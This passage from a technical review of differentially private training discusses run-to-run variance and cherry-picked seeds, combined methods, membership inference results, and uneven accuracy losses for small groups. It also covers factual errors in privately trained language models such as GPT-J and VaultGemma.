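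| From scratch, best minus worst run | 3.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuned, standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned, best minus worst run | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When models are trained from scratch at ε = 8, the difference in accuracy between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. About a third of such comparisons would therefore show a spurious gain or loss of more than 1.3 points. Averaging three runs on each side lowers the standard deviation to about 0.8, so a one-point improvement is still weak evidence. Fine-tuning results vary far less, so a half-point difference can be convincing.

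Selective reporting makes false improvements more likely. In a simulation based on the fine-tuning runs, Bao and Bindschaedler drew ten runs at random, kept the best three as the "new method" and compared them with three random runs of the same method. Under a common informal test, a new method counts as better if its mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean plus the baseline's standard deviation. This test produced a false improvement in 36% to 40% of 1,000 trials, depending on ε. The paired t-test did so in 15% to 19%, compared with about 5% when seeds were not cherry-picked. Without differential privacy, the rates were 35% and 14%, so selection causes most of the problem and privacy noise adds only a little.

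Reporting only the best runs produces a false gain, and its size depends partly on privacy. If results are normally distributed, the best three of ten runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. That is only 0.1 accuracy points for fine-tuning at ε = 1 but a full point for training from scratch at ε = 8, as much as several published methods claim to add.

Choosing a seed also breaks the privacy guarantee. Researchers often publish their seeds so that others can repeat an experiment. This is harmless in ordinary training, but in DP-SGD an attacker who knows the seed can regenerate every noise vector and subtract it. Even if the seed stays secret, picking the most accurate one leaks information in the same way as keeping the best of several tuning runs, because the accuracy depends on the private data and the selected noise no longer has the Gaussian distribution that the proof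 assumes.

### Which gains add up

Large batches were part of the common set-up, so the other methods' gains came on top of them. Further combinations added less than the separate gains would suggest. The table gives gains in points over the same baseline of 71.7%:

| Combination | Best single method | Sum of separate gains | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation multiplicity and layer order | 6.1 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
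| DP-Mix and layer order | 6.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| ScaleNorm and layer order | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| ScaleNorm and augmentation multiplicity | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| All three: ScaleNorm, augmentation multiplicity and layer order | 6.1 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

DP-Mix with the better layer order is the only combination that clearly beats its best component used alone. ScaleNorm adds nothing once another method is in place. This is probably because the methods overlap. Normalisation, layer order and averaged copies can all make gradients steadier or shorter before clipping, so the first one added would already remove much of the damage from clipping.

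Mixed ghost clipping should compute the same clipped gradients as the ordinary method, but it raised accuracy by 1.3 points with the original layer order and lowered it by 1.3 points with the best one. The clipping probably caused neither change, which suggests that accidental differences can be this large.

At every ε from 0.1 to 8, four membership inference attacks did no better than guessing against plain DP-SGD and two more accurate methods, augmentation multiplicity and DP-Mix. The attacks used only the models' outputs and failed even at ε = 8, the weakest guarantee tested, so their results cannot show whether one method leaks more than another.

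### Small groups can lose more

A model's average accuracy can fall slightly while its accuracy for one group falls a lot. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found this pattern in several tasks. When they trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. Accuracy also fell more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 training examples, and for rare classes of animals and plants.

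To study why private training loses more accuracy on underrepresented classes, one experiment cut the number of MNIST training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training still recognised 97% of 8s, compared with 99% of 2s. Private training at ε = 6.23 recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on 8s was 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them.

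A rough calculation shows why. A batch of 256 contains on average 2.3 examples of the digit 8 and about 28 of each other digit. With C = 1, the clipped gradients of the 8s add up to a vector of length at most 2.3, and those of a common digit to at most 28. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which is small compared with 28 but not with 2.3. Without clipping, the 8s partly make up for being rare, because examples that the model gets wrong have long gradients. Clipping removes that advantage, as it did for the outlier in the data 0, 0 and 3.

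The privacy guarantee itself does not require this loss. It limits how much a model can learn from one or two people, but for a group of 500 records, ε = 6.23 grows to about 3,100, which is effectively no restriction. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) construct a task on which noisy training generalises better than ordinary gradient descent, so in principle it need not lower accuracy even on average. Better training methods might therefore help small groups too, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used batches of only 32 to 256 in their image experiments.

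Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, tested this with a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a public collection of 14 million photographs. They fine-tuned it on two sets of chest X-rays:

| Dataset | AUC at ε = 1 | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (224,000 images) | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
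| MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images) | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% |

They then divided the MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex and race, and subtracted each group's AUC from that of all patients. Averaged over 20 runs, these disparities were about the same at ε = 8 as without privacy. The change in disparity varied more for small groups but centred on zero for groups of every size. They report similar results at smaller ε and for models trained from scratch on some of the datasets used in earlier work. They attribute the large disparities in earlier studies to inaccurate models rather than to privacy itself.

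This is good evidence that private training can treat groups about as equally as ordinary training does, but privacy lowered the overall AUC by less than two points at ε = 8, which left little loss to distribute unevenly. Berrada and colleagues also warn that the result may hold only for groups above a minimum size, and they advise checking each application separately. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so error rates could still differ between groups at the single cut-off a clinic has to choose for everyone.

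*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that a disparity on one measure of performance need not appear on another. Tuning hyperparameters directly on private models, instead of reusing settings from ordinary training, did not reliably remove the extra disparity, though it could give a better balance between accuracy and fairness. A DP-SGD variant designed to reduce the disparity was sensitive to its hyperparameters.

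### Factual errors in language models

Private training affects a fact that appears in only a few documents much as it affects a small group. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) measured how private training affects the facts a model gets right. The researchers fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, whose training data end in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that people wrote after that date. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens.

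They then gave the model each title and had it write an article. Another language model split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims. The last column covers older articles from GPT-J's original training data that were not used for fine-tuning:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
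|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% | 30.6% |

The private models made more false claims than the model fine-tuned without privacy, but about as many as GPT-J had made before fine-tuning. Private training mostly failed to add new facts but did little damage to old ones. The failure still matters because the models answered questions about subjects they had not learned. For example, when asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, both private models described a video game.

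Five graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI topics and found a larger difference. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the claims from the non-private model and 32% of those from the model at ε = 16. The automatic checker often disagreed with the students, so the true differences may be larger than those in the table.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. The non-private run used batches of 8 for 15 epochs, while the private runs used batches of 4,096 for 20 epochs, so the non-private model received 384 times as many updates. A longer private run with other settings might have learned more.

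Private pretraining had a larger effect. On the AI articles, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On the science articles, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. The largest GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science articles, although its training data predate them and VaultGemma's probably include them. Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but shares its training data, scored about the same as Gemma 3 1B on both sets.

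Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, some of which lead to false statements. In their fine-tuned models, the set of words that made up 90% of the probability grew as ε fell. Perplexity did not reveal the problem, since on a science topic the private model often had lower perplexity than the non-private one but made more factual errors.

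Another experiment tested how often a model must see a fact to learn it. GPT-2 was trained for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, with each fact repeated between 1 and 60 times per epoch. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after seeing some of them 900 times.

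As with the digit 8, the guarantee does not rule out learning these facts, since 60 copies of a record at ε = 13 have a combined ε of up to 780. The exact thresholds may not apply to larger training runs, because there were only five facts at each frequency and 580 sentences per epoch in all, very little data for private training.
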